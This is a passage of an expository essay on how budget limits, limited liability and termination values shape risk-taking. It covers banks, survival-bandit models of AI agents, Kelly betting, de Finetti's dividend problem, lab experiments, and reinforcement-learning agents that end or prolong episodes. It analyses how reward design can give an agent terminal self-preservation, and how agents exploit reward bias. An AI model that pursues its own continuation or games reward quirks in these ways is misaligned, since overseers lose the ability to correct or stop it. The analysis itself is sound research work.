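The owners in this example count every dollar equally. In *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, Gollier, Koehl and Rochet (1997) studied a risk-averse firm deciding how much to invest in a risky project. With limited liability, the firm always takes on more risk than it would if it were fully liable. When its value is below a certain positive level, it will "bet for resurrection" by investing the largest amount it can.

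In the coin game, even a cautious player may gamble when its loss is capped. Suppose a player values final wealth by its square root, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. With one round left and $1, gold is worth half the square root of 11, about 1.66, and silver is worth the square root of 2, about 1.41, so this player gambles, as a risk-neutral player would. Its caution does lower the budget at which it is indifferent between gold and silver, from the risk-neutral player's $8 to $2.

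*Risk-Taking Behaviour With Expected Utility and Limited Liability*, an earlier version of the work, notes that more equity does not necessarily reduce the risk a firm chooses to take. This also happens in the coin game, but for a different reason. With two rounds left, the player takes silver at $10 but gold at $11.

The firm in these models does not have to plan over a series of rounds, but the bank in *Can Limited Liability Increase Stability for Banks* (2025) can adjust its portfolio over time. In the paper's one worked example, a risky loan has a 10% chance of default, and a default wipes out 60% of its value. Without limited liability, the bank holds as much of this loan as it is allowed to. With limited liability, it holds less at first and moves up to the maximum as maturity approaches. The timing resembles that of the survival bandit, but the paper's explanation is that less volatility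 remains near maturity, so the bank can add the risky loan without adding much risk. The bank is therefore not gambling, and a single set of parameters can't show how common the pattern is.

### What distressed banks did

Banks are the usual place to look for real gambles of this kind. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a rescue shift part of a bank's losses to others, and a bank close to failure has little of its own left to lose. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) note in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* that writers on banking have used the phrase "gamble for resurrection" for decades. They cite Freixas, Rochet and Parigi (2004), who call such gambling typical of banks in financial distress.

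*How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020), by the same three economists, tests that view on US banks in two ten-year periods, 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, each of which contains a banking crisis. It counts a bank as distressed in a given quarter if both its equity as a share of assets and its Z-score, an estimate of how far it was from default, were in the worst tenth of the sample. About 4.1% of the quarterly observations in the first period met this definition, and 3.1% in the second. Being distressed added about 17.8% to a bank's chance of failing within three years in the first period and 19.3% in the second, when the average failure rates were 2.0% and 1.7%.

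On average, these banks borrowed less and took less risk, the opposite of what we should see if the gambling incentive dominated. Outside a crisis, a distressed bank raised its equity ratio by about 0.80 percentage points over the following year. The increase was smaller during a crisis. Banks closed branches, cut staff and dividends, and raised new equity. Their Z-scores improved, their earnings became less volatile and their share of non-performing loans fell. Loans to the banks' own executives also declined, though a manager abusing a last chance might have been expected to increase them.

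Banks that gambled might have failed and dropped out of the data, so Ben-David and colleagues checked the results only one quarter ahead, when few banks have time to disappear, and found much the same. The banks that did fail were shrinking their assets and workforces in their last quarters too. Their leverage, or debt relative to equity, rose sharply, but this was because they were making large losses and most raised no new equity.

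The study is good evidence that distressed banks don't typically gamble, but weaker evidence that they have no incentive to. Ben-David and colleagues observe only the net result, so the banks might have cut risk further without the incentive, and some individual banks may have gambled. They list several forces that could outweigh the incentive, including regulation, managers' interests and charter value, which is what a bank's licence is worth in future business. Charter value is the bank's continuation value. Most of the distressed banks did not fail, and a bank that expects years of profit if it recovers is closer to the ten-round player than to the one with a single round left, so the survival bandit would also predict caution.

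A regulator can also force a bank to act safely, so cautious behaviour doesn't prove that the bank preferred it. In 1991 Congress passed a law meant to close failing banks before they could harm the deposit insurance fund, and distressed banks behaved differently after it. Yet they cut their leverage less in the second period than just after the law took effect, so regulation can't explain the pattern in any simple way. The banks that went on to fail most resemble the player in the last round. The study mostly reports changes in their size, and a shrinking bank can still hold risky loans.

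## When the agent and its principal do not bear the same losses

A company's creditors pay for losses from gambles that its owners can't cover. Someone who hands a task to an AI agent can end up in the same position. If a trading program empties its account and leaves the firm in debt, the program's run is over but the firm still owes the money. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this a liability asymmetry. They also study the conflict that arises when the principal cares about more rounds than the agent plans for.

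### Who pays for the loss beyond the budget

In the 2025 model, the principal's utility is

Uₚ = E[Σ Rₚ(Yₜ, bₜ)], where Rₚ(Y, b) = R(Y) if b > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Neither the agent nor the principal gains anything more once the run has ended. But the principal's losses have no cap, so a final reward of −100 counts as −100 for the principal whatever the budget was. For any policy, the agent's expected return therefore exceeds the principal's by the expected loss beyond the budget.

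With 10 points of satisfaction and one round left, the AI assistant gives the extreme answer, which is worth 9 to it but only 4.5 to the principal, who loses another 90 points one time in twenty. The principal would have preferred the moderate answer, worth 7.

The assistant and its principal can disagree even when a moderate answer can't end the conversation. If the assistant has between 20 and 50 points, a moderate answer is safe in this sense, but in the last round the assistant still prefers the extreme one because it can lose at most 50 points, while the principal can lose 100. Above 50 points, they agree.

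Jarne Ornia and colleagues derive the conflict from Theorem 3. When the theorem's condition holds, the agent takes the action with the largest upside, whichever action the principal prefers. The agent and principal can also disagree when the condition doesn't hold. At 10 points, the extreme answer's extra upside is only 0.5, far less than the budget, so the theorem doesn't cover the disagreement just described.

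In the coin game, such a conflict can cost the principal money over several rounds. A player with $1 and three rounds left flips the gold coin first and expects to finish with about $6.88. If a principal has to pay the player's debts, the same policy leaves the principal with an expected $1.25. Flipping the silver coin in all three rounds would have left the principal with $4.

### Penalties inside and outside the cap

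The principal might try to prevent the extreme answer by increasing the penalty for its worst outcome, say from −100 to −1,000. But an assistant with 10 points still loses only 10, and the conversation ends with either penalty, so the extreme answer is still worth 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues rightly say that the penalty "has no effect" here.

*Emergent Risk Awareness under Survival Constraints* concludes that, under resource constraints, penalties don't discourage undesired outcomes. This holds only where the loss already reaches the cap. An assistant with 150 points would survive a loss of 100, so a larger penalty would take more of its budget and could end the conversation.

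Giving the agent a penalty on top of its lost budget has a different effect. The table shows how much each answer is worth to the assistant, again with 10 points and one round left, calculated from the paper's probabilities.

| Charge outside the cap | Ask for detail | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 30 if the user is very dissatisfied | 1 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 200 if the budget runs out | 1 | −12 | −1 |
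| The whole loss beyond the budget | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |

Any penalty above 20 for a very dissatisfied user makes the moderate answer best. A flat penalty for ruin never does this, because at 10 points the moderate answer is more likely to end the conversation. Once the flat penalty exceeds 160, the assistant asks for more detail instead of answering. Penalising the assistant for the whole loss beyond the budget gives it the same utility as the principal.

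If an agent is cautious because its designer penalised termination by ruin, that caution is no longer evidence of what return maximisation alone produces.

### Can better rewards rule out the worst outcome?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider reward shaping, in which the principal changes the rewards attached to outcomes. They assume the principal can base these changes on the outcome and the budget but not on the action, so it can't directly reward the assistant for giving a moderate answer. The cap applies after the change.

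Their Proposition 1 concerns an outcome Y′ that the principal wants to avoid at a given time. If two of the available actions have no possible outcome in common, the principal can shape the rewards so that the agent's best policy avoids Y′ with certainty. This is because at least one of the two actions can't produce Y′, and the principal can add a bonus to every outcome of that action until the agent prefers it.

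In the assistant's case, asking for detail always leaves the user neutral, and no other answer does. With 10 points and one round left, the assistant asks for detail if it gets a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user. Asking for detail rules out a very dissatisfied user, but the principal gets 1 point instead of the 7 it could expect from a moderate answer.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues add that if the assistant couldn't ask for detail, it would be impossible to rule out a very dissatisfied user at low budgets. The two remaining answers can both satisfy the user. We can check this claim with a calculation that isn't in the paper. We keep the budget at 10 with one round left and add 50 to the rewards for "dissatisfied" and "satisfied", which become 30 and 60.

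- Moderate: 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 60 = 57
- Extreme: 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 10 = 56.5

The assistant now gives the moderate answer, which can't leave the user very dissatisfied, so the claim is wrong. Any bonus above 40 has the same effect, because the moderate answer always earns the bonus and the extreme one earns it only 95% of the time.

The argument works for any problem of this kind in which some action can't produce Y′. The principal can add a bonus to all of that action's outcomes. An action that can produce Y′ will sometimes miss the bonus, so a large enough bonus outweighs any advantage that action had. Proposition 1 is therefore true, but its assumptions are stronger than necessary, because the two actions may share outcomes as long as one of them can't lead to Y′.

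However, the remedy also rewards dissatisfaction. The assistant now earns 30 points for a dissatisfied user, three times what it used to earn for a satisfied one. If it had an answer that was sure to annoy the user, it would give that answer rather than ask for detail.

A smaller bonus can reduce this distortion but not remove it. Compared with the extreme answer, the moderate one replaces a 5% chance of a satisfied user and a 5% chance of a very dissatisfied one with a 10% chance of a dissatisfied one. The cap fixes the worst outcome at −10, so if a satisfied user is still worth 10, the moderate answer has the higher expected value only when a dissatisfied user is worth more than zero.

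### An agent that doesn't look far enough ahead

An agent and its principal can bear the same losses and still disagree if the agent plans for fewer rounds than the principal cares about. A designer may have chosen the short horizon, or the agent may lack the computing power for a longer one.

The small case from the discussion of caution isolates the effect, because no loss in it exceeds the budget. With a budget of 1, the agent gambles if it plans seven rounds ahead and plays safe if it plans eight. Suppose the principal cares about 100 rounds, but the agent always plans only seven ahead. It then gambles every time and can expect a total of about 234, compared with about 258 for an agent that plans for all 100 rounds. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 10% chance of going broke in the first round.

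Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate how much longer the agent's horizon would have to be before it chose the safer action. An extra round is worth something only to an agent that survives to play it, so each added round helps the safer action more. Let g be the amount by which the safer action is behind at the current horizon, β its advantage in the probability of surviving the present round, and δ what an extra round is worth to a survivor. The number of extra rounds needed is then roughly

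ΔT ≈ g / (β · δ).

In the small case with one round left, g is 1.6, β is 0.1 and δ is about 2.6. These values give a little over six, so the agent needs seven extra rounds, and it does switch at eight rounds.

The published estimate is cruder. In it, ΔT is proportional to the best policy's whole value divided by β, with an unspecified constant. Using the whole value in place of g treats the safer action as worthless, which raises the answer in the small case from about six to ten. The derivation also puts a lower bound on what each action gains from an extra round and compares the two bounds, but their difference needn't be close to the difference between the gains. Finally, it uses the survival probabilities at a budget of zero, where any loss is fatal.

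Dividing the best value by the survival advantage does not reliably predict when the assistant stops giving the extreme answer. With 10 points and one round left, the best value is 9 and asking for detail has a survival advantage of 0.05 over the extreme answer. The ratio is 180, and the assistant stops giving the extreme answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds, but the 180 is in points, not rounds. If every reward and the budget were ten times larger, the ratio would be 1,800 and the assistant would make the same choices. Converting the 180 points to rounds, at 7 points per round, gives about 26, which is far too few.

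The estimate fails because it leaves out the eleven requests for detail that the assistant needs to get past 20 points. A successful extreme answer followed by one request would get it there in two rounds, and the nine lost rounds cost about 63 points. Avoiding a 5% risk of ruin is worth about 0.35 points for every round in the horizon, so the safe route pays off only at around 180 rounds. (That this matches the first figure is a coincidence.)

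A longer horizon may also just delay the gamble, as it does for the coin-game player with twelve rounds. To prevent the gamble, the principal would have to stop the run early or make the agent always plan the same number of rounds ahead.

### How large a penalty for failure has to be

Control engineers often subtract a large penalty when a system fails, with no budget to cap it. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out when this guarantees safety. They call a state viable if some way of acting from there avoids failure forever. Once a system leaves the viable states, it will fail sooner or later. They prove that every return-maximising policy stays safe if the penalty exceeds

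p* = [ R_U · (1 − γ^(F+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^F.

Here F is the longest possible delay between leaving the viable states and failing, and R_U is the highest reward per step during that delay. R_out is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the viable states, R_in is the lowest reward for one that ends inside them, and V_min is the lowest value of the best safe policy from any viable state. The bracket is an upper limit on what the agent could gain by failing. Dividing by γ^F offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives F steps late. With a discount factor of 0.9, this multiplies the required penalty by about 2.9 for a delay of ten steps and about 194 for fifty.

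In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses a point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains a point per unit of time as it falls off the edge. With the paper's settings, the penalty for hitting the ground has to exceed about 4.4 to deter the robot if the fall lasts one unit of time, and about 295 if it lasts five. A short-sighted agent therefore needs a much larger penalty, or one that arrives sooner.

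The proof assumes that actions have deterministic results, that rewards are bounded, that F is finite and that the agent starts in a viable state. Massiani and colleagues also show that a penalty can't make the agent take a small, chosen amount of risk. In their example, the principal wants the agent to take a fatal but rewarding action with probability 0.1. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, so any probability is optimal.

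The survival bandit has random outcomes, so this theorem doesn't apply to it directly. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows randomness in undiscounted tasks where an agent has to reach a goal. It defines a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of failure, which may be above zero. Its threshold for the penalty is the range of possible rewards multiplied by D/C, where D is the longest expected time to the end of a run and C is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. When the agent's choices have little effect on safety, C is small and the penalty has to be large.

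They also claim that any penalty below the threshold makes the best policy unsafe, which can't be true of every task. Suppose rewards range from −0.1 to 1, and a goal worth 1 and a hazard are each one step away. The formula gives a threshold of 1.1, but the agent will choose the goal even with no penalty. The formula also fails when two different policies are equally safe, because C is then zero.

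A designer who can't calculate a threshold might make the penalty very large instead. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on distilling the reasoning of language models, proves that the best policy's probability of failure falls to zero as the penalty grows without limit, provided that some policy satisfies the safety constraint and has a finite expected return. If no such policy exists, an infinite penalty gives every policy a score of minus infinity. In a survival bandit where every arm can lose, an infinite penalty would therefore score careful and reckless policies the same, while a finite penalty would still favour the careful one.

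Many training methods also reward an agent for varying its actions, which gives even unsafe actions some probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty can then make the policy completely safe. A large enough penalty can still push the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level, and it makes the agent's most likely action safe. This penalty has to be larger when the objective gives more weight to variety. The researchers tested a reward for variety together with a penalty of 500 for entering an "unhealthy" state on a simulated hopping robot. When variety had a high weight, some training runs produced a robot that hopped forward as intended, while others produced one that stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy, like an assistant that only ever asks for more detail.

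## When the best policy for return leads to certain ruin

An agent that protects its budget whenever doing so raises its expected return can still be certain to go broke. In the cases described so far, a little caution early on secured many profitable rounds later. Two older problems, one about gambling and one about dividends, show what an optimiser does when it would have to give up more return to survive than it would gain by surviving.

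### Double or nothing

Suppose a player can stake any part of its wealth on a bet that it wins with probability 0.6. A win adds the stake to its wealth and a loss takes the stake away. Each dollar staked earns 20 cents on average, so a player who maximises expected wealth stakes everything in the last round. Working backwards, it also stakes everything in every earlier round. After ten rounds its expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.19, times its starting wealth. But it ends with nothing unless it wins all ten bets, which happens with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If it does win them all, it has 1,024 times its starting wealth.

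This happens because the value of the player's budget no longer drops sharply at zero. With k rounds left and a budget of b, the player's expected final wealth is 1.2ᵏ · b, a straight line through zero. Losing half the budget halves that expected wealth, and losing the last dollar reduces it by no more than losing any other dollar. In the earlier small case illustrating caution, the first unit of budget was worth the most because an agent with one unit could already take the same profitable action as a rich one. Here the stakes grow with the budget, so a poor player that is ruined loses only the chance to make small bets. Limited liability doesn't explain the result, since the player can't lose more than it has.

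The best policy becomes cautious again once the stakes can no longer grow. If the house accepts no stake above $1, a player with $1 still bets all of it with one, two or three rounds left, but only 75 cents with four rounds left. The 25 cents it holds back could still grow by 20% a round for three rounds, while further winnings would soon run into the limit.

### Betting for growth

Most people would not stake everything ten times in a row, and there is a well-known rule for staking less. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed in 1956 that a gambler should maximise the long-run growth rate of wealth. A player who stakes a fraction f of its wealth every time multiplies that wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over many rounds, its wealth grows at an average rate per round of

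g(f) = 0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f).

This growth rate is highest when f is 0.2, at about 2% a round. It falls to zero at a stake of about 39%, and if a player regularly bets more than that, its wealth will shrink towards nothing in the long run, even though every bet is in its favour. The table compares three players after ten rounds, each starting with $1.

| Stake in each round | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of ruin |
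|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $6.19 | $0 | 99.4% |
| Half | $2.59 | $0.71 | 0 |
| One fifth (Kelly) | $1.48 | $1.22 | 0 |

Economists and gamblers have argued for decades about which of these players is rational. Supporters of Kelly's rule point out that, given enough rounds, someone who follows it is almost certain to finish ahead of anyone who regularly stakes a different fraction. The economist Paul Samuelson replied that this doesn't make the rule better, because it ignores how far ahead or behind one finishes. 99.4% of the time, the Kelly player beats the player who stakes everything, yet the Kelly player has less than a quarter of that player's expected wealth. Samuelson thought the rule suits people who value money by its logarithm, and that others should bet differently.

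Samuelson is right that, over any fixed number of rounds, someone who values every dollar equally makes no mistake by staking everything. The case for Kelly is stronger when the game has no final round. Staking everything still gives the highest expected wealth at whatever date the game might stop, but a player who continues forever ends up with nothing, with probability one.

Kelly's rule keeps the player solvent, but only because its objective already penalises ruin. The rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of losing everything rules out a bet.

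### A firm that pays dividends

The dividend problem is more instructive than the case of the player who stakes everything, because its agent, unlike that player, manages its budget carefully and still goes bankrupt. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti posed it in 1957 for insurance companies. Actuaries had concentrated on an insurer's probability of ruin, but a company that aims only to avoid ruin will build up reserves for ever and never pay its owners. De Finetti proposed that it instead maximise the expected discounted value of its dividends.

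*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) studies a version in which a firm's cash reserve fluctuates randomly around an upward trend. The firm can pay out any part of the reserve at any time, and it fails permanently when the reserve reaches zero. The reserve is the firm's budget, but money counts towards the firm's objective only when it is paid out. In the survival bandit, a reward counts as soon as it arrives, so an agent never has to choose between collecting its return and keeping its reserve.

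The result depends heavily on what counts as profit. Dutta and Radner first consider a firm that maximises the discounted value of its earnings, whether or not it pays them out. This firm would never pay a dividend, since doing so would only shorten its life. They reject this definition of profit because investors would never receive any money.

A firm that maximises discounted dividends pays out nothing while its cash is below a certain level, b*, and immediately pays out everything above that level. Extra cash protects the firm against a run of losses, but each dollar adds less protection than the one before. At b*, a dollar kept in the firm adds exactly a dollar to its value, so above it the owners do better to take the money.

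This rule makes bankruptcy certain. The reserve can never rise above b*, so a long enough run of losses will always empty it. Each time the reserve returns to b*, there is some chance that it will fall to zero before it gets back there. That chance may be small, but it doesn't shrink as the firm ages, and the firm faces it repeatedly. Dutta and Radner prove that even the expected time to bankruptcy is finite.

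A firm that pays out less than it earns can escape. Suppose its earnings have an average of m per unit of time and a variance of s, and it pays a steady dividend of w, which is less than m. If it starts with a reserve of y, it survives for ever with probability

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y / s].

The firm's reserve tends to grow without limit, so a loss that would have been fatal in its first year hardly matters in its hundredth. *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale* (Radner, 1996) shows that a legal or practical limit on dividends can have the same effect. If the firm can't pay out money as fast as it earns it, even a profit maximiser may survive for ever. Without such a limit, Radner finds that bankruptcy is again certain, as he and Larry Shepp had already found for firms of fixed capacity.

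Dutta and Radner also let the firm choose among business activities whose earnings have different averages and variances. Although the firm is certain to fail, when its cash is close to zero it picks the activity with the highest ratio of average to variance. A firm that cared only about survival would make the same choice, so someone who observed the firm only at these times could mistake it for one. As its cash grows, it moves to activities with higher earnings and more risk, and at b* it takes the highest average available. Its value function flattens as cash increases, and they note that this shape comes entirely from the possibility of bankruptcy, which makes it an induced risk attitude like the ones described earlier.

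### One firm in numbers

Suppose the firm earns 1 per unit of time on average, with a variance of 1, and discounts the future at a rate of 0.1. Write V(x) for its value with a reserve of x. Below b*, where the firm pays nothing, the Bellman equation becomes

½V″(x) + V′(x) − 0.1 · V(x) = 0.

The first term is the effect of random ups and downs, the second is the effect of average growth, and the third is the cost of waiting. Three conditions complete the problem. A bankrupt firm is worth nothing, so V(0) = 0. At b*, a dollar inside the firm is worth a dollar outside, so V′(b*) = 1, and for the best possible level V″(b*) = 0 as well. The solution is proportional to

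exp(0.0954x) − exp(−2.0954x),

and setting its second derivative to zero gives

b* = 2 · ln(2.0954 / 0.0954) / (2.0954 + 0.0954) ≈ 2.82.

The firm therefore keeps a reserve worth a little under three units of average earnings. With that reserve it is worth exactly 10, and its mean time to ruin is about 137. The next table shows what happens if the firm starts with 2.82 and uses a different level. (If the level is lower, it pays out the difference at the start.)

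| Pays out everything above | Expected discounted dividends | Mean time to ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.51 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 8.94 | 25 |
| 2.82 | 10.00 | 137 |
| 4 | 9.31 | 1,482 |
| 5 | 8.49 | about 11,000 |

Moving from 2.82 to 4 would make the firm last almost eleven times as long but cost it 7% of its value. A profit maximiser turns this down because a discount rate of 0.1 puts nearly two-thirds of the weight on the first ten units of time. A dividend paid at time 137 counts for about a millionth of one paid today. The firm still pays for a good deal of survival, since its expected life is more than thirteen times those ten units, but it stops where further survival would cost more than it brings in.

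For a more patient firm, with a discount rate of 0.01, the best level rises only to 5.26, but the mean time to ruin rises to about 18,000. Bankruptcy remains certain at any positive discount rate, though it may take so long that nobody would ever observe it.

Paying steady dividends would give the firm a chance of lasting for ever, but would lower its expected return. If it starts with a reserve of 2.82 and pays 0.5 per unit of time, it survives for ever with a probability of 94%, but its expected discounted dividends are only 4.8. If it pays 0.9, the probability of survival falls to 43% and the expected return rises to 7.1.

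The firm can gain a chance of surviving for ever while giving up much less value if it follows the profit-maximising rule for the first 100 units of time and then, if still solvent, switches to a steady dividend of 0.5. The switch lowers its value today by less than 0.0005, because anything that happens after time 100 is so heavily discounted, yet it gives the firm roughly a 43% chance of surviving for ever. Dutta and Radner use a similar policy in one of their proofs. Certain ruin is therefore a fragile result in one respect, since an agent that misses the maximum by less than one part in 20,000 might escape it. But the firm also has almost no incentive to survive for ever under this objective, so a tiny advantage elsewhere would be enough to make it give up the chance.

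### Who is left after a long time

Dutta and Radner were writing about firms, not AI agents. They were challenging Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that economists can safely assume that firms maximise profits, because the market eliminates those that don't. If profit maximisers are certain to fail and some other firms are not, the firms that survive in the long run should be ones that don't maximise profits.

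For that to work, investors have to be willing to fund the other firms. Dutta and Radner show that they will if firms differ enough in how productive they are. The least productive firm that can still attract money has to maximise profits to offer investors the going return. A more productive firm can offer the same return and keep what is left over as a larger reserve. If a new group of firms enters at regular intervals, and each group includes at least one with a chance of lasting for ever, the long-lived firms accumulate. The profit maximisers keep failing and being replaced, so their share of all firms falls towards zero.

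The argument does not hold if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only copies that maximise profits. The model also leaves out the possibility that a firm holding too much cash might be taken over. With the figures above, "the long run" means many times 137 units of time, during which much else would change.

The warning about inferring motives from survivors does carry over. Selection alone could produce a population of old firms with large reserves, as in the earlier example of the thousand trading programs. Abel and Panageas find a related effect in a model of a firm that can't raise outside funds and so has to hold cash. Averaged across all the settings they allow, more volatile income has no effect on how much cash a firm aims to hold. But among the firms that haven't run out of cash, those with more volatile income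 tend to aim for more. An economist who studied only those firms might conclude that each one responds to risk by saving more.

### People who kept too much cash

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows exactly how much survival is worth to the participants. *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014) had people play the dividend problem for money. Each participant began a period with 40 points in an account and chose a threshold. The balance then moved up or down by a fixed amount five times a second, with upward steps slightly more likely. Whenever it rose above the threshold, the participant received the excess. If the balance reached zero, it stayed at zero for the rest of the period. The period ended at a random moment, and any points still in the account were lost. The random ending has the same effect as discounting, since a point left in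 the account may never be collected.

Oprea compared two kinds of setting. In one, the threshold that maximised expected earnings also kept the account solvent most of the time. In the other, the threshold that maximised expected earnings usually led to bankruptcy before the period ended. In the main version of the second setting, that threshold was about 7 points, and a participant who chose it would survive only 15% of the time.

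Participants in the high-survival setting moved towards the best threshold as they gained experience. Those in the low-survival setting continued to keep far too much cash in the account. Further treatments in the supplement to Oprea's paper show this contrast clearly. In four of them, 130 people played 60 periods each and could change their threshold at any time.

| Treatment | Size of step | Chance of a step up | Best threshold | Survival at best threshold |
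|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low survival, low threshold | 1.5 | 52% | 10.84 | 33% |
| Low survival, high threshold | 2.5 | 52% | 22.10 | 34% |
| High survival, low threshold | 0.74 | 57% | 10.84 | 88% |
| High survival, high threshold | 1.5 | 56.5% | 22.01 | 88% |

In the two high-survival treatments, the median thresholds settled near 11 and 22, the levels that maximise earnings. In the two low-survival treatments, the medians stayed well above the best thresholds. These two groups chose similar thresholds, although the best threshold was twice as high for one group as for the other.

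Another treatment tested whether more feedback would correct the habit. In it, 23 people managed four separate accounts at once, with the same settings as in the table's first row, and were compared with 11 people who had one account. By the end of 50 periods, the median threshold was 23 with four accounts and 24.5 with one, both more than twice the best level of 10.84. With only 11 people in the comparison group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. By the method used for the firm above, a threshold of 23 gives expected withdrawals of about 37 points per period. The best threshold gives about 41, and a participant who emptied the account at the start would have had 40 for certain.

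Ordinary risk aversion can't explain why participants held so much cash. Bankruptcy or the random ending can wipe out points in the account, but not points already withdrawn. A person who dislikes uncertain earnings should therefore choose a lower threshold than a risk-neutral person, and someone with an extreme dislike of uncertainty should empty the account immediately. Oprea calculates that in the main low-survival setting, the best threshold falls from 7 to 4, then 2, then 0 as risk aversion increases. The typical participant could have earned more on average, with less uncertainty, by holding less cash.

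Boredom is a more serious possibility. When participants can adjust the threshold during a period, those who go bankrupt have nothing to do until the next one. Oprea designed the main experiment to remove this motive by fixing the threshold at the start of each period, and people still hoarded. The payment rule may have contributed to the hoarding in that version. Participants earned 5 cents for each point withdrawn above 30 in a period, so 10 points and 29 points both paid nothing, which reduced the cost of gambling on a high total. But people also hoarded in the treatments with adjustable thresholds, where the deduction applied to the total over all periods.

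Oprea concludes that people are biased towards survival, probably because they mistake staying solvent for earning money. In most of life the two go together, as they did in the high-survival setting, where the bias would have been very hard to notice. The bias showed only where survival didn't increase earnings, which is also where instrumental and terminal self-preservation lead to different choices.

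Survival-minded behaviour is much harder to interpret when survival is rewarded. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, had groups of four compete for a prize of 100 points. In each round, each player received 100 points, decided how much to invest, and won a share of the prize proportional to their investment. After each round there was a 10% chance that one player had to leave, and in one version it was always the player with the lowest payoff in that round. If players maximise their earnings in the round, the equilibrium is for everyone to invest 18.75. Investing 25 guarantees a player at least the average payoff of the others, so it is the natural choice for someone who wants to stay.

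When the lowest earner had to leave, average investment was close to 25. This could reflect a preference for survival or, equally, an attempt to maximise total points. Against three opponents who invest 18.75, raising one's own investment to 25 lowers earnings by about half a point per round, while a player who has to leave loses roughly 100 points for every round it misses.

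## What termination is worth to the agent, and what it can know about it

In Duffy and colleagues' contest, leaving hurts a player only because those who stay go on earning. Likewise, in most of the models described so far, termination is worth nothing and the agent expects to gain by continuing. Jarne Ornia and colleagues, for instance, set every reward after ruin to zero.

Subtracting a constant from every reward can change whether an agent prefers to continue or stop. Suppose an agent earns 1 point a round for up to ten rounds and may stop before the first round or after any other. It continues to the end to earn all 10 points. If we subtract 2 from every reward, continuing to the end brings −10 and stopping before the first round brings 0, so the agent stops immediately. If it couldn't stop early, every policy would lose the same 20 points, so the subtraction wouldn't change which policy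 was best.

In general, let N be the number of rounds the agent lasts and c a constant added to every reward. Then

E[Σ (rₜ + c)] = E[Σ rₜ] + c · E[N].

Adding a constant c to every reward therefore gives the agent an extra c for each round it exists. With discounting, the extra term is c times the expected value of Σ γᵗ·1[alive at t], which is Altman's formula for terminal self-preservation. A designer who adds a point to every reward, perhaps only to avoid negative numbers, gives the agent a reason unrelated to its task to exist for longer.

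In the trading example, the change can come well before continuing stops being worthwhile. Suppose the firm scores each trade by its profit minus a benchmark, while the account still changes by the full profit. With $2,000 in the account and two rounds left, these are the program's expected scores if it makes the volatile trade in the last round.

| Benchmark per trade | Steady trade first | Volatile trade first |
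|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2,500 | 2,250 |
| $500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| $1,000 | 500 | 750 |
| $2,000 | −1,500 | −750 |

Above a benchmark of $500, the program no longer protects the account. At $500, the last round is still worth 1,000 to it, but a 50% chance of losing that amount no longer outweighs the 500 that the steady trade gives up. Above $1,500, the last round has negative value, so bankruptcy becomes an advantage. If the firm let the program trade on credit, the volatile trade would be better by 500 at every benchmark.

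In the survival bandit, ruin is never an advantage, because each reward is also a change in the budget. The agent maximises its expected final budget, which can't be lower than the zero it gets from ruin. An agent has a reason to seek termination only if its score can fall while its budget doesn't, or if it can end the run without first losing its budget.

### Agents that end their episodes early

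In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards over many runs, or episodes. The value of an ended episode is often an implementation detail. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes the simple case above as a pair of benchmarks. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. All rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes early does well on the negative task and badly on the positive one.

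Such biases are common in imitation learning, where an agent infers its goal from an expert's behaviour. One popular method trains a classifier to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert, and rewards the agent for actions with a high D. Designers have used both −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. Both rise with D, but they are not interchangeable. Suppose the agent imitates the expert so well that D is 0.5 at every step. Over 1,000 steps it collects about +693 with the first formula and −693 with the second. If it could end the episode at once with an action the expert would almost never take, with a D of 0.01, its total under log D would be about −4.6 instead of −693.

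*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how an agent with log D as its reward tends to end its episode as soon as it can, to avoid collecting more negative rewards. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way failed to learn tasks in which an episode could end in several ways. Positive rewards can create the opposite bias, which is easier to miss. An agent that learns to keep a simulated robot upright may look like a good imitator when it is mainly prolonging the episode. *DERAIL* warns that scores are misleadingly high when the bias happens to suit the task.

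One remedy is to give termination a value of its own. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) adds a state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and learns a reward r_a for being there. The final step is then worth

r_T + γ · r_a / (1 − γ),

so with a discount factor of 0.99, even an r_a of 0.1 adds 9.9 points. The paper reports that plugging this formula in directly was much less stable than letting the agent learn the value step by step. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out a cost, which is that the remedy turns a task of limited length into an endless one. *Addressing reward bias* objects that an agent may have several ways to end an episode, of which only some complete the task.

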